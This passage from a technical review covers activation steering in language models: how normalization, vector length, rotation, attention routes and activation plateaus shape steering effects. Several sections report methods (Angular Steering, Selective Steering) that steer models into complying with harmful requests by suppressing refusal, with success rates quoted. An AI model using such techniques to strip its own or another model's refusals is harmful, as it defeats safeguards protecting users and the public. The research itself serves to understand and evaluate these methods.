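The length of a block's output doesn't depend on the length of the activation it is added to. A perpendicular output of length 30 turns an activation of length 100 by 17 degrees, but turns one of length 1,000 by less than 2. Later blocks can therefore hardly change the activation's direction after a very large steering vector is added. This makes the steering harder to undo, and also keeps those blocks from adding what is needed to predict the next token.

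One can state this exactly. Suppose someone multiplies the activations of all tokens at one layer by β. The next block reads the same normalized copies as before and produces the same output f, so the new activation is

βh + f = β(h + f/β).

The same holds for every later block, and the final normalization removes the overall factor β. Making all activations 20% longer therefore has the same effect as dividing every later block's output by 1.2.

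### Separating angle from length

Plain addition changes the direction and the length together. Aparin and Gaintseva separate the two by writing an activation as

h = |h|(c·v + √(1 − c²)·e).

Here c is the cosine between the activation and the concept direction, which they call the concept score. The vector e has length 1, is perpendicular to v, and stands for everything else in the activation. Steering can then set the concept score to a target γ and, independently, multiply the length by β:

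h′ = β|h|(γ·v + √(1 − γ²)·e).

They compared six methods within this scheme.

| Method | What it does to each activation | Keeps the length? | Same concept score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition (as in CAA) | Adds αv | No | No |
| Renormalized addition | Adds αv, then restores the length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds αv, with α chosen per token to reach γ | No | Yes |
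| Spherical steering | Turns it until the concept score is γ | Yes | Yes |
| Additive spherical steering | Turns it towards v by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering with norm scaling | Turns it to γ and multiplies the length by β | No | Yes |

Matched addition requires

α = |h|(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c),

which is proportional to the length of the activation. It also makes the activation longer. Starting from a concept score of zero, the length grows by 15% at γ = 0.5 and by 40% at γ = 0.7.

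Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, then steered at every token position, three quarters of the way through each model.

They first tested whether an activation's length carries information about these concepts by training linear classifiers on the full activation, on its direction alone and on its length alone. Accuracy was 58% to 93% with full activations, and removing the length never changed it by more than one percentage point. Length alone gave 45% to 58%, close to guessing. The comparison between full activations and directions is less informative in the Llama and Qwen models, because lengths hardly vary at the last prompt token and dividing by them changes little. But the result also held in Gemma-2-9B, where lengths vary a lot,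 which makes it convincing for these four datasets.

### What a longer activation changes

Spherical steering and matched addition produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. They performed about equally at low concept scores, but at high scores matched addition did much less damage to general knowledge and caused a much smaller rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

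Aparin and Gaintseva held γ fixed and varied β to isolate the effect of length. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity, and the change in the target behaviour in percentage points.

| Concept score γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1.0 | Behaviour, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
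| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer (β = 1.2) cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, with only a small effect on the behaviour. β = 1.2 was best in all 70 test runs at that strength, but the improvement has little practical value. Perplexity was still 84 times its normal level, so the text remained ruined. A better choice is γ = 0.3, which changed the behaviour more and did far less harm, and there the extra length made almost no difference.

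Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can hold both the concept and the context. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, because the next block receives exactly the same normalized activation whether β is 1.0 or 1.2, and the context's share of it is the same.

A simpler explanation, suggested by the equivalence derived above, is that β = 1.2 weakens the output of every later block by a sixth. At γ = 0.7, those blocks receive a badly distorted activation, so much of what they add is probably harmful, and weakening it helps. At γ = 0.1, what they add is mostly useful, so weakening it should do slight harm. The perplexities of 1.10 and 1.12 in the first row fit this explanation.

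Excess activation length is unlikely to be the main reason strong steering breaks text, at least in tests by Aparin and Gaintseva. They compared fixed addition with and without restoring the original length, and the results were almost the same. The correction by Luo and colleagues did not settle this question.

Length mattered little here but a lot in the comparison of matched addition with spherical steering, possibly because the first token's vector is very long. A fixed addition hardly turns that vector, while spherical steering turns it as far as every other token's, which could disrupt later attention to it. Additive spherical steering also turns every token's vector by a set amount, and at high strength it did much worse than renormalized addition, although both keep the length. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered would test this explanation.

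The direction of the remaining context also matters. When Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and the concept score fixed but turned e by 0.2 radians (11 degrees), perplexity rose by a further 22% to 23%.

### The case for rotation

Others draw the opposite conclusion from normalization and argue that if blocks use only an activation's direction, steering should rotate activations without changing their length. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) traces this approach to Householder pseudo-rotation, a 2024 method. The best-known version is Angular Steering, by Vu and Nguyen.

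They first point out that activations grow with depth, which makes a good α hard to find and different for each layer. They also show that adding a vector and then normalizing is the same as rotating the activation towards that vector by less than 180 degrees. Unlike α, an angle is bounded and means the same thing in every layer.

Angular Steering works in a fixed plane, spanned by the concept direction b₁ and a perpendicular direction b₂ that captures how the concept direction shifts from layer to layer. Let p be the part of the activation that lies in this plane. To steer to an angle θ, the method replaces p with a vector of equal length:

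h′ = h − p + |p|(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂).

The rest of the activation keeps its full share of the length, so the method preserves the context far better than a large addition does. But this also limits how strong the steering can be. If a fifth of the activation's length lies in the plane, the concept score cannot go above 0.2.

This contradicts Aparin and Gaintseva less than it seems to, because the two methods rotate different vectors. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized copy at the entrance to each block, so the raw activation changes only through what the blocks add. Aparin and Gaintseva rotate the raw activation itself, whose length determines how much weight later blocks have. Their finding about extra length does not apply to a copy that the model discards after the block uses it.

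Rotation also steers no more strongly than well-tuned addition, though it is easier to tune. Vu and Nguyen steered six models to stop refusing harmful requests, using tuned addition and the adaptive version of their rotation method, which rotates only activations that point towards refusal. The two methods had identical success rates on HarmBench, a classifier of harmful replies, ranging from 63% to 88% across the models. On another classifier, rotation scored one or two percentage points higher in two models and the same in the rest. Similar results are mathematically expected, because both methods moved activations within the same plane in this test.

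*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) provides some evidence that rotation can work better than addition. A rotation that preserved length defended models against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update did.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) makes the strongest claim for preserving length. It argues that Angular Steering breaks down in small models because it fails to preserve length. The paper's method rotates activations only in layers where the two classes fall on opposite sides of zero along the concept direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this made the model comply with 74% of harmful requests, compared with 39% for adaptive Angular Steering and 13% for the standard version. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

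Dang and Ngo are mistaken that Angular Steering changes the activation's length. The method replaces p with a vector of the same length in the same plane, so the total length stays the same. They infer the change in length from a proof that the formula changes the activation when θ = 0, but an activation can change without changing length.

Their main test of length preservation doesn't show whether preserving length helps, because both formulas it compares preserve length. With the same layers and the same angle, their rotation achieved 85% in Qwen2.5-3B and Angular Steering's formula achieved 0%. But Angular Steering turns p *to* the given angle, whereas their method turns it *by* that angle, and they had chosen the angle that worked best for their own method.

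The choice of layers seems to explain their good results better. In the same model, rotating in the selected layers achieved 85%, rotating in all layers 55%, and rotating in a random half of the layers 0%, though the angle was again one that suited the selected layers.

### The Gemma exception

Methods that preserve length often assume that activations at a given layer all have about the same length, and so lie roughly on a sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports this in the four models it studies. Aparin and Gaintseva found it in some models but not in others. At the last prompt token, the coefficient of variation of the lengths averaged 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B, where it ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

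If activations have an average length of 100 and the variation is 53%, a push of 50 gives a cosine of 0.73 for an activation one standard deviation below the average length and 0.31 for an activation one standard deviation above it. Among tokens that Gemma generates, the variation is only 21%, and the cosines are 0.53 and 0.38. A fixed strength therefore has a less even effect in Gemma than in the other instruction-tuned models, but the difference is moderate for generated tokens.

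Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the variation to Gemma 2's architecture, which normalizes each block's output as well as its input. They did not test this hypothesis, and the mechanism is not obvious. The length of a sum depends on the lengths of its parts and on how closely their directions align. Normalization gives every output a standard length, which might make their sum more regular, but the alignment could still differ between inputs. Comparing two models that differ only in the extra normalization would settle the question.

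Strength seems unusually hard to set in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of α there than in the other models. In Dang and Ngo's tests, addition failed completely in both Gemma models. None of the replies counted as harmful on HarmBench, and the models could answer almost no benchmark questions. Yet with tuned strengths, Vu and Nguyen achieved 63% in Gemma-2-9B by addition, the same as by rotation. The failure therefore probably came from the strength or another setting, not from addition itself. Dang and Ngo's scores for addition and standard Angular Steering are also identical on every harmfulness and refusal measure in all eight models, which suggests that they did not tune addition separately.

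## Whether attention and the output layer use the added vector

A steering vector can pass through normalization with a large share of the activation and still do nothing, because later blocks and the unembedding may not respond to its direction. Two properties of a direction matter here, and they are easy to confuse:

- A direction is decodable if projecting activations onto it separates examples with the concept from examples without it.
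- A direction is used if changing the activation along it changes what the later layers compute.

Researchers test whether a direction encodes a concept with a probe, a classifier trained on activations. They test whether later layers use that direction by changing the activation along it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, which are always equal on natural inputs, and the later layers compute only 2h₁. A probe that reads h₂ then classifies as well as one that reads h₁, but adding any multiple of (0, 1) to the activation leaves the output unchanged.

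### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

The weights of a linear probe can differ from the difference of means even when both come from the same activations. Let the concept z be +1 or −1, and let n be random noise, with

h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n.

The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the noise gives h₁ − h₂ = z. The difference of means is (2, 0), because h₂ has the same mean in both classes. Steering along the probe's weights would lower h₂, which changing the concept itself never does.

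*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states that Σw is proportional to the difference of means, where w is the weight vector of a standard linear discriminant probe and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The weight vector and the difference of means point in the same direction if, for example, the noise is equally large in every direction, which is rarely true in a language model.

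Probes steer better when they are restricted to directions that later layers respond to strongly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, this restriction lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% but improved steering substantially, often to the level of difference-of-means vectors.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best controls it depends on the behaviour. The angle was close to 0 degrees for a formatting choice (whether to wrap JSON in code markers) and about 83 degrees for hallucinating facts about things that do not exist.

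A model can also use a direction that doesn't work well for steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could detect a language model's failures on medical questions, but fixed vectors did not correct them. Erasing the decodable direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using it. Removing information that a computation needs is easier than supplying the right information for each question.

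### Reading the answer off early

A steering vector affects the output most directly through the unembedding. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes measuring in advance whether a concept is aligned with the unembedding. The measure requires no training and uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. A concept's linear accessibility at that layer is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the top token.

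The full Linear Accessibility Profile adds two measurements for each layer. One is how often the logit lens produces the answer after a small trained MLP corrects the activation. The other is how strongly small random changes to the activation affect the logits.

Billa built 25 contrasting pairs, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, with balanced classes and matching templates, and could test steering on 24 of them. For each pair, Billa added the difference of means at every layer and recorded the largest rise in the target token's probability. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between peak accessibility and this rise was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the Europe and Asia pair had a peak accessibility of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. Both values were zero for the "ancient" and "modern" pair.

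Many of the pairs had almost no accessibility and hardly responded to steering, which inflates the correlation. Among pairs whose accessibility peaked above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These subsets contain only 9 to 14 pairs. Accessibility is therefore fairly good at separating pairs that hardly respond to steering from more promising ones, but it ranks the promising ones reliably only in some models.

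Billa distinguishes three regimes:

| Answer found after the MLP's correction | Answer found by the logit lens alone | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | The concept is not yet in the activation | No steering method works |
| Often | Rarely | The concept is present but encoded nonlinearly | Difference of means fails, other methods may work |
| Often | Often | The concept is aligned with the output | Difference of means works |

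The middle regime can last for many layers. When Gemma-2-2B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, the corrected activation gave the right answer for 91% of prompts at layer 5, whereas the logit lens gave no right answers before layer 18. Steering these sequences had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model, but worked at layer 24.

### Not aligned does not mean nonlinear

A low score on the logit lens does not show that a concept is nonlinear, because the lens applies only one linear map, the unembedding. Suppose the concept lies along h₁ at layer 10, the unembedding reads only h₂, and a block at layer 20 copies h₁ into h₂. The concept is linear at layer 10, but its accessibility there is zero. Steering along h₁ at layer 10 would still work, because the later block would copy the added amount into h₂.

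Billa's own results suggest that misalignment explains part of the gap. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear correction to each layer, raised accessibility for geography questions at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.26 to 0.70. It shortened the middle regime but did not eliminate it. However, the tuned lens was trained on general text, while the MLP was trained on the concept's own prompts. Training a linear correction on those prompts would show how much of the remaining gap is nonlinear.

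Billa also reports that ordinary linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. This may not be evidence of a decodable but unused direction, because "November" was the answer to only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts. If the probe's task was to distinguish those prompts from the rest, always guessing "not November" would have been 98% accurate.

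The measure works because most of a vector's effect near the end of the model is direct. Billa projected each steering vector through the unembedding and found that the logit it gave the target token also predicted steering success, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84. Even and odd numbers were an exception. They had moderate accessibility but barely responded to steering. The difference-of-means vector for them was short and gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher logit than "odd".

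A vector added further from the output can instead act through later blocks. Shih and colleagues edited the activation at one token and changed the model's prediction at a later one, so attention must have carried the effect. CAA also worked best just over a third of the way through Llama 2 13B Chat, whereas accessibility in Billa's models was zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers.

Billa's main tests all used single-token answers. No single token's logit could represent a trait like flattery or honesty, so it is unclear what to look for with the logit lens when steering traits. Low accessibility is a good reason to doubt that a late-layer vector will produce a particular word, but a weak reason to give up on steering a trait from the middle layers.

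### When steering only injects a label

A higher probability for the right token is also weak evidence that steering changed the computation behind it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examines a case where steering seemed to repair a model's reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It always answered "entailment", so it was almost perfect on rules such as "if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice" and always wrong about contradictions such as "Alice is married to Alice".

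Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes and added the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16. Applying it only to the contradiction questions raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. They then applied the same vector to 500 questions about rules the model had already mastered, where a real repair would not have changed the answers. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

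Two further tests support this explanation. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant directly to the label logits gave the same accuracy as steering. And steering only at the final label token produced 100% recovery, while steering only during the written reasoning before that token produced none and left the reasoning unchanged.

It is less clear why the vector pushed the model towards "contradiction". Almost all the successes were entailment questions and almost all the failures were contradictions, so one would expect their difference to push towards "entailment". The main test also covers only one small model, because the second model Yuan and Vlachos tried got fewer than half of the supposedly mastered questions right without steering. But the conclusion depends on the vector's effect rather than its origin, and a vector built from errors on a standard inference dataset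 did similar damage.

Vectors trained for mathematics can work in much the same way. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where no later block can process it. The vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Without the vector, adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The bias towards this token was useful because the opening word led the model into a better solution.

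### Where a head looks and what it copies

Before the last layer, a steering vector can also act through attention. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's normalized activation: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score that token i gives to an earlier token j is

s_ij = q_i·k_j/√m,

where m is the number of components in a query. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum:

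a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il).

The head's output at token i is the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j. The queries and keys determine the weight a_ij on each token j, and the value v_j is the vector that token contributes to the sum.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, worked out what happens when someone adds a fixed vector r to one of the three at every token:

- Added to the values, it turns the output into Σ_j a_ij(v_j + r). Since the weights sum to 1, this equals the old output plus r, wherever the head looks.
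- Added to the keys, it raises all of token i's scores by the same amount, q_i·r/√m. Softmax ignores a constant shift, because the common factor cancels in the fraction, so nothing changes.
- Added to the queries, it raises the score for token j by r·k_j/√m. This amount depends on the key, so the weights can change.

The vector's effect on the keys cancels only if every token receives the vector. CAA steers only the tokens after the user's prompt, so the change to their keys can shift attention between the prompt and the reply. The derivation also leaves out the rotation that Llama and Gemma models use to encode token positions. A vector added to the keys before that rotation would not cancel exactly.

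### How steering the queries moves attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, use the formula for queries to explain a side effect. With a steering strength of α, the ratio between the weights on two tokens j and l changes to

a′_ij/a′_il = (a_ij/a_il)·exp(α r·(k_j − k_l)/√m).

Steering changes a head's attention weights only if it changes the keys' scores by different amounts. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the price in a maths problem and 20% to another word. If steering lowers both scores by 2, the weights stay the same. If it lowers only the price's score by 2, the ratio of the weights falls from 4 to 4·e⁻² ≈ 0.54, and the price gets 35% of the attention.

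Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than 30 tokens in texts of about 250 received 80% of a head's attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. When they steered the queries towards power-seeking at strength 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one generated token.

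When asked for the total cost of a $15 pizza plus a tip, the steered model replied that the problem did not give the price of the pizza. At strength 5, it wrongly reported missing information in 11 of 100 maths problems, which the unsteered model never did. It solved 53 of the problems, compared with 75 for the unsteered model.

A vector added to the queries can act within a head only by changing its attention, so preventing all changes in attention would also remove the vector's effect there. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik removed from each vector the directions in which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variance eliminated most of the steering effect.

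### Protecting only the important tokens

Their repair, key-orthogonal projection, blocks only shifts of attention between focus tokens and the tail:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the balance most.

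Attention can still shift among the focus tokens or within the tail. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Corrigibility is scored from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages. The last two columns measure abilities that steering should not change.

| Method | Corrigibility | True and informative answers | Science questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
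| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with projection | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| CAA | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |

The projection kept nearly all of the steering effect and prevented most of the damage. The damage without it looks worse than it would in careful use, because the comparison used the strengths that maximized the target behaviour, regardless of the effect on other abilities, and applied CAA to every layer, although people usually apply it to one. But the projection also helped at a fixed strength. In the test with 100 maths problems, it raised correct solutions from 53 to 70 and reduced false reports of missing information from 11 to 1, while power-seeking hardly changed.

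In another test, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik shortened the original vectors to the same length as the projected ones without changing their direction. Truthfulness was practically the same (64.5 against 64.1), but the average score on commonsense and maths questions was 36.4 with the shortened vectors and 62.6 with the projected ones, so the projected vectors' shorter length does not explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that moving attention away from important tokens causes much of the damage from query steering, at least in this model.

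Long texts make the problem worse. The same model had to find a fact in a long document and put its answer in quotation marks, with a steering vector in place of the formatting instruction. As the document grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, query steering's success rate for adding the quotation marks fell from 89% to 36%, and its accuracy at finding the fact fell from 99.5% to 73%. With the projection, the model added the quotation marks 72% of the time at 16,000 tokens and found the fact 88% of the time. Longer documents probably make steering worse because they have more tail tokens to draw attention away. This test covered only one formatting task.

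### The route through values and MLPs

Studies of ordinary residual-stream steering seem to find the opposite. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) presents a case study of refusal in three models. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered levels removed only about 9% of the steering effect on average. Freezing the value vectors removed 64%, and hiding the steering vector from the MLP blocks removed 45%.

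Sinii and colleagues found something similar for maths vectors added just before the final layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the vector after the attention block, so that only the MLP and the unembedding received it, preserved more than half of the gain. Including it in one particular head's values as well restored the rest, whereas including it in any single head's queries or keys made little difference. This fits the formula for values, in which the head adds the same transformed vector to its output whatever its attention weights are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the vector after attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the remainder.

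The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because the vector enters the model at different places. Query steering can affect the output only by changing attention weights, so attention has to matter. A vector added to the residual stream reaches the queries but also the keys, values, MLP blocks and unembedding, and those other routes may produce the behaviour first.

Torop and colleagues measured how strongly they could steer queries and values before the answers got worse. The limit for queries was three to eight times as high as the limit for values. When they added one vector to the input of the attention block, which moves queries and values together, the limit was about the same as for values alone. At that strength, the queries move only a fraction of the distance they could move without making the answers worse. A vector added to the residual stream probably has a similar limit,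 which would explain why attention weights contribute so little to its effect.

Setting the two strengths separately often gave better results. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised corrigibility from 1.56 to 3.61 on the four-point scale, compared with 3.03 for a single vector at the attention input. Whether steering the queries or the values works better also depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the values produced a higher share of true and informative answers to open questions than steering the queries (83% against 66%). Steering the queries did better on multiple-choice questions (84% against 79%), possibly because the prompt already contained the correct answer and the model only had to attend to it.

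The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng et al. and Sinii et al. asked what produces the intended behaviour, while Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik also asked what damages other abilities. A vector added to the residual stream could produce the behaviour through values and MLP blocks but damage other abilities by changing the attention weights. One could test this by steering the residual stream while holding the attention weights at their unsteered values, and measuring maths and retrieval along with the target behaviour. If maths and retrieval recovered, the changed attention weights would be causing the side effects, even though they contribute little to the target behaviour.

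## Why small pushes are absorbed and larger ones take effect suddenly

A steering vector can point along a direction that later layers use and still have little effect until its strength passes some threshold. One proposed reason is that natural activations lie on activation plateaus, regions in which small changes barely alter the activations in later layers or the output. On this account, steering takes effect suddenly when the push is large enough to move the activation off its plateau.

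*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) formally defines the plateau of a natural activation h as the connected set of activations around h whose outputs lie within a chosen distance r of the output for h. By this definition every activation has a plateau, because a small enough change never moves the output by more than r. The interesting claim is therefore that outputs change unusually slowly near natural activations and unusually fast at the plateau's edge.

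### Flat, then a jump, then flat again

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. When they started from natural activations, the next-token probabilities hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random activations, there was no such flat region. A 40-degree turn is large, since producing it by addition would take a perpendicular vector 84% as long as the activation.

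Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the activation just after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output at first stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped, then stayed close to that of the second. They call the regions where the output barely changes stable regions. When the two last words were "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that similar prompts share a region.

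Models seem to learn these regions. In untrained OLMo models, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance the activation was moved. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Why a crowded space needs error correction

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and any two feature directions usually overlap only slightly. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, positive or negative. Suppose 100 features are active at size 1, and a later layer reads a feature that is inactive. The reading should be 0, but the overlaps typically add up to about √100/64 ≈ 0.16. One such error is harmless, but the next layer computes with many slightly wrong readings and passes on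 errors of its own.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied this problem in simple networks that perform logical operations on on/off features. In their basic construction, errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so they follow each computing layer with a correction layer that returns the same features with less interference. This lets a network of width d handle roughly d^1.5 features through very many layers, as long as few features are active at once. The theorem shows that error correction is enough for such computation but leaves open whether real language models do it.

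Suppose each layer corrects a feature's value x by replacing it with 2x − 0.5, limited to the range 0 to 1. A steering vector that raises an inactive feature to 0.4 then has no lasting effect, because the next three layers reduce the value to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A vector that raises it to 0.6 turns the feature fully on, because the same layers increase the value to 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The transition between off and on becomes steeper with each layer.

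Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found the same sharpening in GPT-2 Large, where the plateaus became flatter and the jump steeper with every layer between the change and the measurement. When they held the outputs of the MLP blocks constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without layer normalization, so they are a different phenomenon from saturation, which weakens large pushes rather than small ones.

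Plateaus don't require superposition. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that a model that behaves correctly and represents concepts linearly might show them anyway, and Hänni and colleagues call them only weak evidence of error correction. A more specific prediction of error correction is that a network should suppress generic noise more than it suppresses real features. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards other natural activations left the plateau sooner than random pushes did. But Heimersheim became less confident in this result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, which may account for much of the difference.

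### Testing whether feature directions are special

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compares pure directions with mixtures of them, in a test that does not depend on how sensitive the model is to each direction.

1. Take the last token's activation h at layer 2, for 30 prompts of five tokens each. Rotate it by an angle θ towards a direction d, keeping its length: h(θ) = cos θ·h + sin θ·|h|·d. Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to h.
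2. Measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, and take the median over the prompts.
3. Find the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest θ at which this median passes a threshold. For a pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest movement that the weaker of the two can produce.
4. Repeat this for mixtures of two perpendicular directions, d = cos φ·d₁ + sin φ·d₂, with φ from 0 to 90 degrees.
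5. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, and find the exponent p that best fits

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

Each bracket is the push along one direction divided by the push that direction would need on its own to break the plateau. The equation describes a superellipse. At p = 2 it is a circle in these units, so a mixture of directions needs the same size of push as a single direction. At higher p the curve bulges towards a square, and mixtures need a larger push.

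Error correction in superposition requires p > 2. At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, so the response cannot favour a set of features much larger than that number over all their mixtures.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions are ordinary differences of means for 33 concepts, such as wealth, gender, French and Python.

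| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE latents | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Optimized for a large effect on later layers (MELBO) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

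Differences between unrelated prompts are the best control because they come from natural activations, as contrastive directions do, and differ from them only in lacking a shared concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test in five other models and varied the layers, the threshold and the measure of change, and the mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

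The true exponent p may be higher, since a difference of means only approximates a feature. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. But a direction with a high p is not necessarily a feature, since searches for such directions in preliminary experiments found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

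This is good evidence that models treat concept directions differently from random ones. It is weaker evidence for error correction, because plateaus could also arise from a general robustness learned in training, or because later layers tend to return activations to the surface where natural ones lie.

### How much difference the exponent makes to steering

Suppose two directions are equally sensitive, so θ₁ = θ₂, and a steering vector mixes them equally, so φ = 45 degrees. The equation becomes

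2·(sin θ / (√2·sin θ₁))^p = 1,

which gives sin θ / sin θ₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). Since sin θ measures the sideways push, the mixture needs a push larger by this factor. At p = 2.4 the factor is 1.06, or 6% more. Even at p = 3.4 it is only 1.15. The privilege that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured is real but small, and cannot by itself explain why some vectors steer well and others hardly at all.

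Sensitivity varied much more between directions, by up to a factor of about 70 when measured by the change in next-token probabilities. The exponent excludes these differences by design, because the formula divides each part of the push by the amount needed in that direction.

A real steering vector may mix many more than two features. If the same formula held for n equally sensitive, perpendicular directions in equal parts, the factor would be n^(1/2 − 1/p):

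| Directions in the mixture | p = 2.3 | p = 2.4 | p = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 2.58 |

The rows for 10 and 100 directions are extrapolated, because the experiment mixed only two directions at a time, and p might change with more. If the extrapolation is right, a vector spread over 100 features would need a push about one and a half times as large to leave the plateau, which could matter at low strength.

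Dilution would still matter more. If only one of the 100 features is intended, it receives a tenth of the vector's length, so the vector must be ten times as long as a pure one to move that feature equally far. This is true even in a model with no plateaus.

### Sudden onset without error correction

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a simpler explanation of sudden onset. They assume that the model represents a concept along one direction and that its log-odds rise in proportion to the activation's component along that direction. Steering then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each unit of strength. Examples in the prompt add to them too, with diminishing returns:

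log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−β).

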